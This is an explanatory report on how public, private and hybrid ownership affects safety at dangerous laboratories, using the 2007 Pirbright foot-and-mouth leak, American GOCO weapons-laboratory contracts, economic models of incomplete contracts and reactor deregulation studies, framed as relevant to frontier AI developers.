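# Public, private or hybrid ownership of laboratories that build dangerous technology

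## Who owns, runs and inspects a dangerous laboratory

Britain and the United States both depend on laboratories that handle nuclear weapons, explosives or live animal viruses, and over eighty years they have tried many ways of owning and running them. Civil servants run some. At others, the state keeps the land and buildings and hires a university or an engineering company to do the work. Since the 1990s both governments have transferred laboratories, or the contracts to run them, to private firms, and in 2021 Britain took back the company that makes its nuclear warheads. Each change raised the question of whether ownership affects safety at a laboratory whose accidents would harm outsiders. The question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because there are proposals to nationalise them, part-own them or give them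 public charters.

### Five powers inside one word

The word "ownership" covers several powers that different bodies can hold, as a British accident showed. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a contagious livestock disease, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. Two organisations worked with the live virus on a single site there. The Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, used small amounts in experiments, and Merial, a private company, grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Liquid waste from both ran through shared pipes to a treatment plant that the institute managed. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, judged it very likely that the pipes leaked. The most probable explanation was that live virus in Merial's waste escaped into the soil and something, perhaps a contractor's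 vehicle, carried it to a farm, although the review did not establish which laboratory the virus came from.

The institute, Merial and the environment ministry (Defra) had discussed the ageing pipes for several years without finding the money to replace them, while the government had put £31 million into renewing the site. The environment secretary, Hilary Benn, told MPs that the talks over that money had not covered the drains, and that the institute and Merial were still debating who would pay for new ones (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Minutes of Evidence*).

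Defra licensed and inspected the laboratories, and it also paid for about 65% of the institute's work. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, called this a conflict of interest and concluded that an independent regulator would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked. Callaghan also found that no one was clearly responsible for the whole site. Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak above £100 million. Some of it fell on farmers whose animals never caught the disease but who lost money because of emergency restrictions on moving livestock. The High Court dismissed their claims for damages in 2009, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

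The Pirbright dispute involved five powers. Holding the assets means having title to the land, buildings and equipment, and usually the final say on replacing them. Running the work means employing the staff and directing them from day to day, and whoever does this is the operator, even if it owns nothing. Paying for the work includes deciding whether the operator earns a fee on top of its costs. Inspectors' powers range from looking and advising, which is all that America's Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can do, to prosecuting, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can do. Bearing the losses is more a burden than a power, but it belongs with the others because an organisation that is not liable for the damage from a leak has less reason to replace its drains.

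### Seven forms of ownership

In the simplest form, the state owns the laboratory and civil servants run it. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency that is legally part of the Ministry of Defence, works this way. The US government itself runs only one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, according to Anderson's *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*.

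An arm's-length body is a British public organisation that a ministry owns but its own board runs. AWE, which designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has been one since 1 July 2021. Under the UK government's framework document for the company, *AWE plc* (2021), the Ministry of Defence holds all the ordinary shares, and the staff are public servants but not Crown servants. The ministry owns the sites and their liabilities, while AWE holds the nuclear site licences, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

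The United States mostly uses the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model, in which the state owns the site and equipment, and a private or non-profit body employs the staff and runs the laboratory under contract. The operator can be a university or a business. UChicago Argonne, a University of Chicago body, runs Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, under a new five-year contract that took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Bennet (2026), in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*. Since 2017 a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell has run Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico and California that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, spends more than $20 billion a year on nine of these contracts, according to *National Nuclear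 Security Administration*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's auditors.

A government that sells a laboratory can keep a golden share, which lets it veto certain company decisions. Britain planned to keep one to block any foreign takeover when it sold most of its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), according to Physics World's *UK plans to sell off defence research agency* (2000). Governments hold no such share in ordinary private companies such as Merial, which the state controlled through licences and inspections. Frontier AI developers are private companies too.

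A public charter is a founding document, granted by the state, that sets a company's duties and that the state can withdraw. The American example is Comsat, a satellite operator that Congress created in 1962, although its work was not dangerous. The US Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* authorised a company "for profit" that would not be a government agency, let the President appoint three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, and reserved the right to repeal or amend the law at any time.

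| Form and example | Holds the assets | Runs the work | Pays | Inspects | Bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants (Dstl) | State | Ministry's own agency | Ministry | Safety regulator, which cannot prosecute | State |
| Arm's-length body (AWE since 2021) | Ministry | AWE's board and staff | Ministry, under contract | ONR; a defence regulator for warhead design | Mainly the ministry |
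| GOCO, non-profit operator (Argonne) | State | University body | Energy Department | Energy Department | Mainly the state |
| GOCO, profit-making operator (Sandia) | State | Honeywell subsidiary | Energy Department, with a fee | Energy Department; DNFSB advises | Mainly the state; operator can lose fee |
| Private company with golden share (DERA sale) | Company | Company | Customers, chiefly the ministry | Safety regulators | Shareholders |
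| Ordinary private company (Merial) | Company, on a leased site | Company | Customers | Licensing ministry | Shareholders, and outsiders with no legal claim |
| Public charter (Comsat) | Company | Company, with some state-appointed directors | Investors and customers | Communications regulator | Shareholders |

In the American GOCO rows, the state bears most of the losses because it indemnifies operators, promising to pay damages they would otherwise owe. The body that pays for the work also inspects it, much as Defra did at Pirbright. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes NNSA offices at each weapons laboratory that oversee every aspect of its operations.

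Powers can also shift while the legal form stays the same. The National Research Council's committee found that scientists and managers were spending more and more of their time getting approvals, even to buy office supplies. Although the contractor formally ran the laboratories, the funder had taken over part of their management.

"Privatisation", like "ownership", can mean several things. From the 1990s until 2021, private firms held the shares in AWE, but the ministry kept the sites. The DERA plan put the business itself up for sale. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, only the operating contract changed hands.

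### University and no-fee operators in America

The US government has always owned the Los Alamos site but has never run the laboratory. According to the history *Los Alamos*, the University of California got the job of operating it on 1 January 1943 and soon signed a non-profit contract with the Army. In 2006, in a change often described as privatisation, a company that the university shared with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses took over, for a much larger fee.

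The university joined the project with so little information that its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, once speculated in public about a "death ray" (Pelfrey, 2018, *History's Coils*). Sproul meant the work to end with the war, but the university stayed and in 1952 took on a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Congress had already included the wartime contract model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains.

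For decades the university followed a principle of "no gain/no loss". It took a modest fixed payment for its costs, and its fee stayed under $10 million a year for each laboratory until the contracts changed. Laboratory staff were university employees, so the government could not dismiss them. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, ran into this limit after a spy scandal at Los Alamos in 1999. He brought reporters to a breakfast meeting and demanded on camera that the laboratory's director, John Browne, fire several people, but Browne refused.

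The university worked without profit, but it was not an attentive manager. In 1970 a faculty committee called its management "nominal" and the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". Pelfrey's account suggests that closer supervision came later, largely under pressure from the Energy Department.

Sandia began as a branch of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. The University of California's regents wanted to give it up because they thought an academic institution should not work on ordnance in peacetime. In May 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take it on as "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, agreed but insisted on a contract with no profit or fee.

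*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia itself published, traces this to the "merchants of death" stigma that had attached to the chemical company DuPont after the First World War. Wilson also worried about the Justice Department's lawsuit to break up AT&T. He wanted the record to show that the government had come to the company, so that nobody could call the contract a "wedge" in the lawsuit. Even without a fee, an operator can care a great deal about its reputation and its standing in Washington, and those concerns may make it more careful or more inclined to keep quiet.

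When AT&T gave up Sandia in 1993, performance-based pay was already spreading. The University of California's 1992 contracts had introduced a larger fee that depended on performance. By 1999, according to GAO's *National Laboratories*, about half of 18 Energy Department laboratory contracts had performance fees, but the department had not evaluated their effects.

A National Academies study of the Army's research laboratory argued that a contractor under the GOCO model can have an insider's access to plans and secrets and an outsider's freedom to hire, fire and buy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* adds that contractor staff are largely insulated from political pressure and so can speak out honestly. Browne's refusal fits that claim, though Sandia has an interest in the arrangement.

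### Why safety culture is hard to see from outside

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people report hazards and stop unsafe work, even when stopping is expensive. Callaghan thought that without it "the best regulatory framework in the world will not deliver its objective". Good equipment does not make up for a poor safety culture. Merial's plant at Pirbright was state-of-the-art and the institute's laboratories were old, but Spratt warned against concluding that Merial was the safe one.

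Staff at both organisations at Pirbright reported minor accidents, apparently without being blamed, which is a good sign. But the institute's biological safety officer did not seem to know that Merial's waste probably contained live virus. Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer, and so was responsible for both production and containment.

An outsider has to infer such habits from records that the laboratory's own people produce. A low accident count may mean few accidents or few reports, and linking pay to the count makes it even harder to interpret. Lucibella and Levine's *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore* reported critics who said that the new contracts there encouraged staff to underreport accidents. The article gives no example of a hidden accident, so it is evidence only of an incentive and of distrust. It also says that from 2009 the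 operators replaced published performance reports of more than fifty pages with single-page summaries, citing proprietary information. That left outsiders with less information to check the critics' claim.

Safety paperwork can also mislead inspectors, who learn little from a risk assessment about whether anybody follows it. After Terry Jupp, a Dstl employee, died, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found "inadequate or poorly followed risk assessments".

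Comparing laboratories is of limited help. Livermore had nearly the same contract as Los Alamos and much the same contractors, but fewer serious lapses. Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016) quotes a former Los Alamos official who attributes the difference to culture, since Los Alamos grew up around basic science and Livermore around building things. That may be right, but "culture" can easily become a label for any difference the contract doesn't explain, and Los Alamos also had to manage high-hazard plutonium work and a large waste operation.

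### Care, accountability and information

Ownership could affect three outcomes, which may not improve or worsen together. One is how carefully a laboratory manages safety, which can be judged by its accidents, its maintenance budget and how it handles warnings. The condition of the drains at Pirbright was evidence of poor care well before any virus escaped.

Accountability means that someone identifiable answers for an accident to a court, a legislature or the people it harmed. Public ownership can strengthen accountability to the legislature while weakening accountability to the courts. The defence secretary answers to Parliament for everything AWE does, but the law does not let HSE prosecute the Crown. After a tank explosion killed two soldiers in 2017, HSE authorised criminal charges against the contractor but only a Crown censure, an official reprimand with no fine, for the ministry.

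The third outcome is how much the government can find out about hazards in time to act, and owning the laboratory does little to guarantee this. *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that AWE's return to public ownership would bring it under the Freedom of Information Act, which had not covered the private company. It also cited a finding by Britain's National Audit Office that nuclear expertise inside the Ministry of Defence had decayed, so the ministry relied heavily on staff on loan from AWE for specialist knowledge. A ministry in that position is not an "intelligent customer", the officials' term for a buyer with enough expertise to judge what its suppliers tell it.

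## Why a profit-making operator might take less care, or more

A ministry that cannot judge what a laboratory tells it depends on the motives of the people who run it. Economists' best-known model of how ownership shapes those motives favours public control where a manager can save money by doing harm that the contract does not cover. The opposite view is that an owner who earns money only while the plant is running will look after it, because accidents are bad for business. Around 2000, American utilities sold dozens of nuclear reactors to companies of that kind, which let economists test the two views.

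### What the contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a company. The choice makes a difference, they argue, because real contracts are incomplete. They cannot specify everything that matters, so whoever holds control decides the rest. A complete contract would let the government impose the same duties on a company as on its own staff. The paper's main example is prisons. A contract can fix the number of meals a day, but it is much harder to specify how good a guard must be, or exactly when a guard may use force.

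In the model, one manager runs the site. The manager's effort on cutting costs, e, saves c(e) but also does harm b(e), which no contract captures. Effort on improvement, i, brings a gain worth β(i) after its own expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The government can see what the manager has done but cannot prove it to a court, so the original contract can neither reward nor forbid it. The two sides bargain afterwards and split the gains from agreeing equally.

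A private operator can cut costs without the government's permission. It keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, which falls on the government and the public. But it can't charge for an improvement until the government agrees to pay, so it ends up with half the gain. A public manager needs permission for both cuts and improvements because the government controls the site. The government considers the harm before it agrees to a cut, so the manager gains only from cuts that save more than they damage.

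A public manager is in a weak bargaining position because the government could replace the manager and still use part of their ideas. The share of a gain that the government would lose without that particular manager is λ, which runs from 0 to 1. The manager can therefore bargain only over that share, and receives half of it.

Managers add effort until the last unit earns back exactly what it costs them. If c′, b′ and β′ stand for the effect of one more unit of effort, the conditions are:

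| | Cutting costs | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private operator | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

In the model, a private operator cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while a public manager does too little of both. Private operation is always cheaper, but its quality can be better or worse than under public management, depending on whether the private operator's extra improvements outweigh the harm from its extra cost-cutting.

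### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that cutting costs saves c = 4√e, that improvement is worth β = 4√i, and that λ = 0.5. Hart and colleagues use no numbers, and they assume that the harm from further cuts never diminishes, but the simpler square roots preserve the trade-off.

In the first case, the hidden harm is b = 2√e, half of what the cuts save. The private operator chooses e so that c′ = 2/√e = 1, which gives e = 4. The cuts then save 8 and do 4 of harm. For improvement, it sets β′/2 = 1/√i = 1, so i = 1 and the gain is 4. Society's surplus is 8 − 4 + 4, minus 5 for the effort, or 3.

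The public manager receives only a quarter of any net gain (λ/2 = 0.25) and so makes little effort, with e = 1/16 for cutting costs and i = 1/4 for improvement. The cuts save 1 and do 0.5 of harm, the improvement is worth 2, and the effort costs about 0.31. The surplus is about 2.19, which is lower than under private operation.

Now raise the harm to b = 3√e, three-quarters of the saving, and leave everything else alone.

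| Hidden harm | Who runs the site | Saving | Harm | Improvement | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√e | Private operator | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2√e | Public manager | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 | 2.19 |
| 3√e | Private operator | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3√e | Public manager | 0.5 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.86 |

The private operator behaves as before, because b does not appear in its condition. It still saves 8, but the public now suffers 6 of harm instead of 4. The public manager cuts even less than before and loses little by it. Public ownership now gives the larger surplus, because the loss from a public manager's lack of drive is much the same in both cases, while the harm from a private operator's cuts has grown. In this example the two arrangements do equally well when the harm is about 2.5√e, or five-eighths of the saving. Neither comes close to the best possible surplus, which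 is 5 in the first case and 4.25 in the second.

The result also depends on λ. If nobody else could carry out the manager's ideas (λ = 1), public operation would yield 3.75 with the smaller harm and would be the better choice there too. That may matter for laboratories, where the government would struggle to replace the few specialists who understand a warhead or a virus.

### From prisons to laboratories

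Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence to test the model. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators played down the gap because the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. Nobody could tell whether the private prison was more violent or reported injuries more fully. Accident counts at laboratories present the same difficulty.

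The other example in the paper is a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, run for the US immigration service by a company called ESMOR. ESMOR won the contract by underbidding a rival, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract described the kind of guard to hire, but left ESMOR room to employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site, who did less than they could have to enforce the contract. Cost-cutting and concealment went together in this case, though one bad company proves little about private operators in general.

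Laboratories fit the model only in part. Under a GOCO contract the state keeps the site, but Hart and colleagues argue that the right to use a site can matter more than legal title to it. They count a company with a contract to run a state prison as its private owner until the contract ends. By that test Honeywell's subsidiary at Sandia is a private operator. In practice, though, officials who insist on approving even small purchases have kept much of the control that the GOCO model gives to the contractor.

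A bigger difference is how the operator is paid. In the model, the operator receives a fixed price and keeps what it saves. The US Energy Department reimburses its laboratory operators' costs and usually adds a fee, so an operator does not keep the money saved by skipping a repair. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover cost-plus payment. An operator paid this way has little reason to cut corners unless its fee rewards savings or speed. Merial kept its own savings, so its case is closer to the model.

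The model also assumes, generously, that government officials see the harm and care about it. At Pirbright the ministry already knew about the ageing pipes, so no private operator had to hide the saving on maintenance from officials.

Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who are less public-spirited. Corrupt ones tend to privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than a warden will pay for an insecure job. Politicians who want to reward public-sector unions keep too much in-house. Neither case covers a ministry that keeps putting off a repair because this year's budget is tight.

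Another assumption is that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the money saved. This is doubtful for a laboratory, where cuts usually do no harm but occasionally do enormous harm. Whether keeping the old drains at Pirbright was a false economy, judged in advance, depends on how likely a leak was.

Hart and colleagues favour private companies for making weapons, because a government can test a weapon against written requirements and because inventiveness is very important. They want nuclear stockpiles and the armed forces to stay public. They argue that a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects, but would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, by which time it might be too late. A nuclear weapons laboratory does both kinds of work. It designs devices that its customer can check against a specification, and it stores and handles plutonium, where waiting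 for a breach could be dangerous.

### Paying for what can be measured

An operator can neglect safety even if it keeps none of the money this saves, because its fee may direct its attention to other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure, to drill basic skills. Factory workers face a similar choice when a firm pays them per item but also expects them to look after the machines.

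In the paper's model, a worker receives a fixed sum plus a payment for each measured result. Because measurements contain errors, stronger incentives make the worker's pay depend more on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. The model's new element is that tasks compete for the worker's attention, so when the employer pays more for one task, effort moves to it from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when the employer could measure output accurately and the worker would respond to a bonus.

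Completed experiments and on-time deliveries of warhead parts are much easier to measure than whether a technician feels able to stop a job that looks wrong. A fee for deliveries will therefore tend to pull managers away from caution. Adding a safety target to the fee may not solve this, since it also rewards underreporting of safety problems. Both problems affect the award fee, the part of an American operator's payment that depends on the government's yearly ratings.

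Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies that do not involve pay. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task, or it can put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Merial instead combined the two kinds of task when it made its site director the lead safety officer as well.

The same paper links the right strength of incentives to who owns the equipment. If the employer owns a machine and nobody can easily track its condition, a worker on piece rates will wear it out, so the incentive to produce should be weak. If the worker owns the machine, they may be too careful with it, so stronger rewards for output make sense. This reasoning supports both the University of California's old "no gain/no loss" terms at Los Alamos, where the state owned everything, and letting a power company that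 owns its reactor earn whatever the market will pay. But neighbours who would suffer from a release of radiation own none of the equipment, and the worker's interest in making a machine last protects them only incidentally.

### Probity

The economist Oliver Williamson offered a different defence of public staff in a 1999 article on public and private bureaucracies. He argued that some of a state's work depends on probity, meaning the staff's loyalty and honesty towards the government they serve. His main example was foreign policy. Ambassadors who earned a bonus for each treaty would have a reason to slant their reports. Modest incentives, secure careers and many procedures make a public service slow and expensive, but they also remove much of the reward for misleading ministers.

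Probity matters for a laboratory because ministers learn about many of its hazards only from its own staff. ESMOR's instruction to its guards is the sort of conduct that worried Williamson. But he did not generally recommend public bodies. According to Dagdeviren and Robertson's *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, his central proposition was that government should run things itself only as a last resort. They call the framework underdeveloped and object that it could be used to justify any form of governance.

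That objection is fair in the case of laboratories. One can argue from probity for having civil servants run them, since staff with secure jobs and no bonus at stake can report bad news more safely, or against it, since civil servants work for the minister whom the news would embarrass. John Browne, the Los Alamos director who refused the energy secretary's demand in 1999, worked for a university. Secure employment seems to help honesty, even when the employer is not the state.

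### The profit in staying open

The case for private operators rests partly on reputation. A company that hopes to win the next contract has a strong reason to avoid a notorious accident, and AT&T worried about its public standing even when it earned nothing from running Sandia. Hart and colleagues accept that competition can correct the private operator's bias if customers notice poor quality and can go elsewhere. They think this works better for schools than for hospitals, because parents can judge a school more easily than patients can judge their treatment. A weapons laboratory has one main customer, which may be a poor judge of quality. Reputation also depends on what other people find out, so an operator can protect it by hiding a near miss as well as by preventing one.

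Commercial reactors offer a stronger argument that profit can encourage care. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so once it is working, each day offline forfeits a large profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, can order an unsafe one to close. An owner who sells power at market prices therefore loses a lot of money from the kind of malfunction that worries the regulator.

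The comparison here is between independent power producers and regulated utilities, not state plants. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned most American reactors. They were usually companies with shareholders, and the authorities set their prices to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. According to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, independent power producers bought almost half of the country's 103 reactors. Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety in pursuit of profit.

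Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested that fear with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in safety at reactors that were sold and subtracts the change over the same period at reactors that were not. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new federal rule, and leaves the effect of the sale, provided that safety would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. The analysis also allows for differences between plants in technology and size. The median sale took place in 2001.

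In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported that four measures fell at the reactors under new owners, relative to the others: "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction; fires; serious enforcement actions by the regulator; and workers' radiation doses. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and Hausman's main claim is only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Output rose at the same time. Davis and Wolfram put the improvement in operating performance at about 10 percent, so the declines did not come from running the plants less.

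Five years later Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for initiating events. After they corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, the effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. If new management had really improved safety, the effect should not depend so heavily on two years. The replication casts doubt on the improvement, but it gives no sign that the new owners made their reactors less safe.

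Evidence from other industries is similar. The trade publication edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. The researchers found no widespread lapses in safety after deregulation, but they warned about the transition.

### Why the reactor result may not reach laboratories

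The companies that bought the reactors faced market prices, but they were also larger than the previous owners. Davis and Wolfram note that by the time of their study three companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity, whereas most utilities had once owned only one or two reactors. A company with a dozen reactors can move its best managers between them and learn from each fault, so experience may explain part of any improvement that seems to come from the profit motive.

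Hausman suggests that the regulated utilities took less care because their customers paid the costs of an outage. If that explanation is right, American laboratory contractors resemble this less careful group. They have no electricity sales to lose, and when a plutonium building closes for safety reasons, the Energy Department keeps reimbursing the payroll. The contractor may lose some of its fee and some goodwill, but far less than the daily income a power company can lose.

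Safety depends more on the inspector when an operator has no sales to lose. Hausman thinks the reactor result relied on a regulator strong enough to close a plant, a power the DNFSB lacks at America's weapons laboratories. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, offers some evidence that outside scrutiny matters. Reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events, even after the study allowed for many other differences. The plants with longer reviews may have differed in ways nobody recorded, but the pattern suggests that scrutiny before a plant opens can matter as much as who owns it.

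Event counts are also hard to interpret because they depend largely on what operators report. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more faithfully but did not change how much care they took. A count could therefore rise at a plant that had become no more dangerous. Emergency shutdowns are less affected than most events, because it is hard to hide that a reactor has stopped supplying the grid. Few laboratory hazards are so easy to notice. The leaking pipes at Pirbright, for example, did not stop either laboratory from working.

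None of the four measures captures a disaster, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small events are also less likely to have a large one. A profit-making owner may protect the plant better than the neighbours. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a post by the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, draws on a book by Kenneth Bergeron about American reactors with small containment buildings, the structures meant to hold radiation in after an accident. Owners spent heavily to make a melted core less likely, but they resisted improvements to the containment. Preventing a melted core saves the company's most valuable asset, while better containment mainly helps the people outside after that asset is already lost. Hausman notes that limits on liability for a catastrophic accident further weaken the owner's interest in protecting those people.

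Hausman warns that an owner about to close a plant has no future profit to protect and may skip repairs. A laboratory contractor near the end of a contract it does not expect to keep is in much the same position, except that the state takes over the building.

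## Profit fees at Los Alamos and Livermore

An American laboratory contractor has no product to sell, so any profit has to be written into its contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration did this at Los Alamos in 2006 and at Livermore in 2007, with fees of tens of millions of dollars a year that depended largely on the agency's yearly ratings of the contractors' performance. During the twelve years of the Los Alamos contract, safety problems halted most of the laboratory's plutonium work, and a drum of its waste burst and closed the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste. Livermore had nearly the same contract and no failure on that scale.

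### Why the contracts went out to bid

The University of California's standing in Washington fell sharply in 1999, when the government jailed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist who had downloaded secret computer codes. Prosecutors brought 59 charges and later dropped 58. In 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, complained of "systematic management failures" and announced that the department would invite bids to run both laboratories, according to Lucibella and Levine. Congress made the competition mandatory in 2004.

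Events at Los Alamos seemed to confirm the diagnosis when computer disks appeared to go missing and a laser beam hit a student in the eye. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, called the staff "cowboys and buttheads" and suspended work for up to seven months, at a cost of $370 million. The missing disks turned out never to have existed, and the mistake was an inventory error. This account comes from *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary of an article by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. He argued that officials had mistaken one person's conduct for the habits of a whole institution, and then tried to fix a culture that was not the problem.

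Lawmakers and the NNSA saw a longer run of management breakdowns. They admired the university's science but thought the university handled purchasing and buildings poorly, and they hoped industry would bring better systems. Only private companies could bid, so the university formed one with Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS. That company, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), took over Los Alamos in June 2006. A sister company with the same four partners, plus the non-profit research organisation Battelle, took over Livermore in October 2007. Many of the same people sat on both boards.

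### How the fee worked

The NNSA reimbursed the contractors' costs and paid them a fee, which it had raised to attract qualified bidders. The University of California never received more than $7.65 million in a year for running Los Alamos. LANS received $63 million in 2008 and $72 million in 2009.

About 30% of the fee was fixed and 70% was at risk, depending on a yearly evaluation. Before each financial year (October to September), the NNSA listed its goals and the money attached to each. It wanted to specify what it expected from the contractor, according to NNSA's *FY 2009 Performance Evaluation Report* (2009). When the year ended, officials at the site wrote an evaluation, and a senior NNSA official decided the marks and the money. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) shows that the evidence included the contractor's own monitoring of its performance.

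Livermore's 2013 result, set out in a letter from the NNSA, is a good example of the arithmetic:

| Area | Share of at-risk fee | Available | Mark | Earned | Met the bar for a contract extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work | 40% | $11.05m | 83% | $9.17m | Yes |
| Other national security work | 10% | $2.76m | 88% | $2.43m | Yes |
| Science and engineering | 10% | $2.76m | 91% | $2.51m | Yes |
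| Operations and management | 30% | $8.29m | 80% | $6.63m | Yes |
| Contractor leadership | 10% | $2.76m | 40% | $1.11m | No |
| Deduction for an acid-splash accident | | | | −$0.37m | |
| Total | 100% | $27.63m | 78% | $21.49m | |

The company also received $11.84 million in fixed fee, a split of almost exactly 30 to 70. It earned a further $7.98 million for work for other customers. For such work, LANS received a flat 2.5% of the expected cost and no incentive fee, according to NNSA's *FY 2012 Performance Evaluation Report* (2012).

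The acid accident cost the Livermore company $365,000, a little over 1% of the money at risk. The company lost more than four times as much for its low leadership mark, which depended largely on officials' judgement.

LANS could also earn a longer contract by performing well. In 2008 it earned its fixed fee of $22.0 million, $41.5 million of the $51.3 million at risk, and a one-year extension, according to NNSA (2008). The NNSA announced that LANS had earned nearly 88% of its fee, but that figure seems to include the fixed fee. LANS earned 81% of the at-risk fee that year and about the same share in 2010, when it received $44 million of just over $54 million. With every extension, it could have kept running the laboratory until 2026. Each extra year was worth roughly another year's fee, so the extensions were probably the larger reward.

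Officials could also overrule the scores. For 2012 LANS scored 68%, below the 80% it needed for an extension. The official who decided its fee, and who soon became head of the NNSA, granted a waiver that gave LANS the extra year and more money. The advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico learned of the waiver only after suing for the full evaluation, according to its *More WIPP Fallout* (2014). Congress then required the NNSA to report any future waivers to its committees. A contractor that expects such leniency has less reason to worry about a low score.

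### The plutonium stoppage of 2013

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other plutonium atoms. If enough plutonium sits close together, the chain reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. In a workshop this would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, though it would not cause an explosion like a bomb's. Laboratories prevent it by limiting how much plutonium workers may put in one place and by controlling its shape, its spacing and any water around it. Specialists calculate the limits for each task and post them where people work.

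In August 2011 technicians at the Los Alamos plutonium building put eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. According to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017), a few more rods nearby would have triggered a disaster. In 2013 workers accidentally switched two containers in a vault and exceeded a limit there, according to a trade-press report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog.

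The laboratory had known for years that its calculations were deficient. The Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) traces the problem back to 2006, the year LANS took over. Staff had since logged about 250 actions concerning the criticality programme. Hundreds of safety evaluations were deficient, mostly because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the limits. LANS set a schedule for rewriting the evaluations, and in 2008 it agreed with the NNSA's local office on a simpler interim check that the limits were cautious. Specialists began leaving in 2011, and the rewriting slowed. By June 2013 two criticality analysts remained, and LANS estimated that it needed about 25. With fewer analysts on the workshop floor, workers broke the rules more often.

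On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused all work with plutonium and similar materials in the building. The DNFSB had reviewed the programme that May. In a letter, it told the energy secretary that some of the faults were longstanding and pointed to flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor's checks on itself (DNFSB, 2013).

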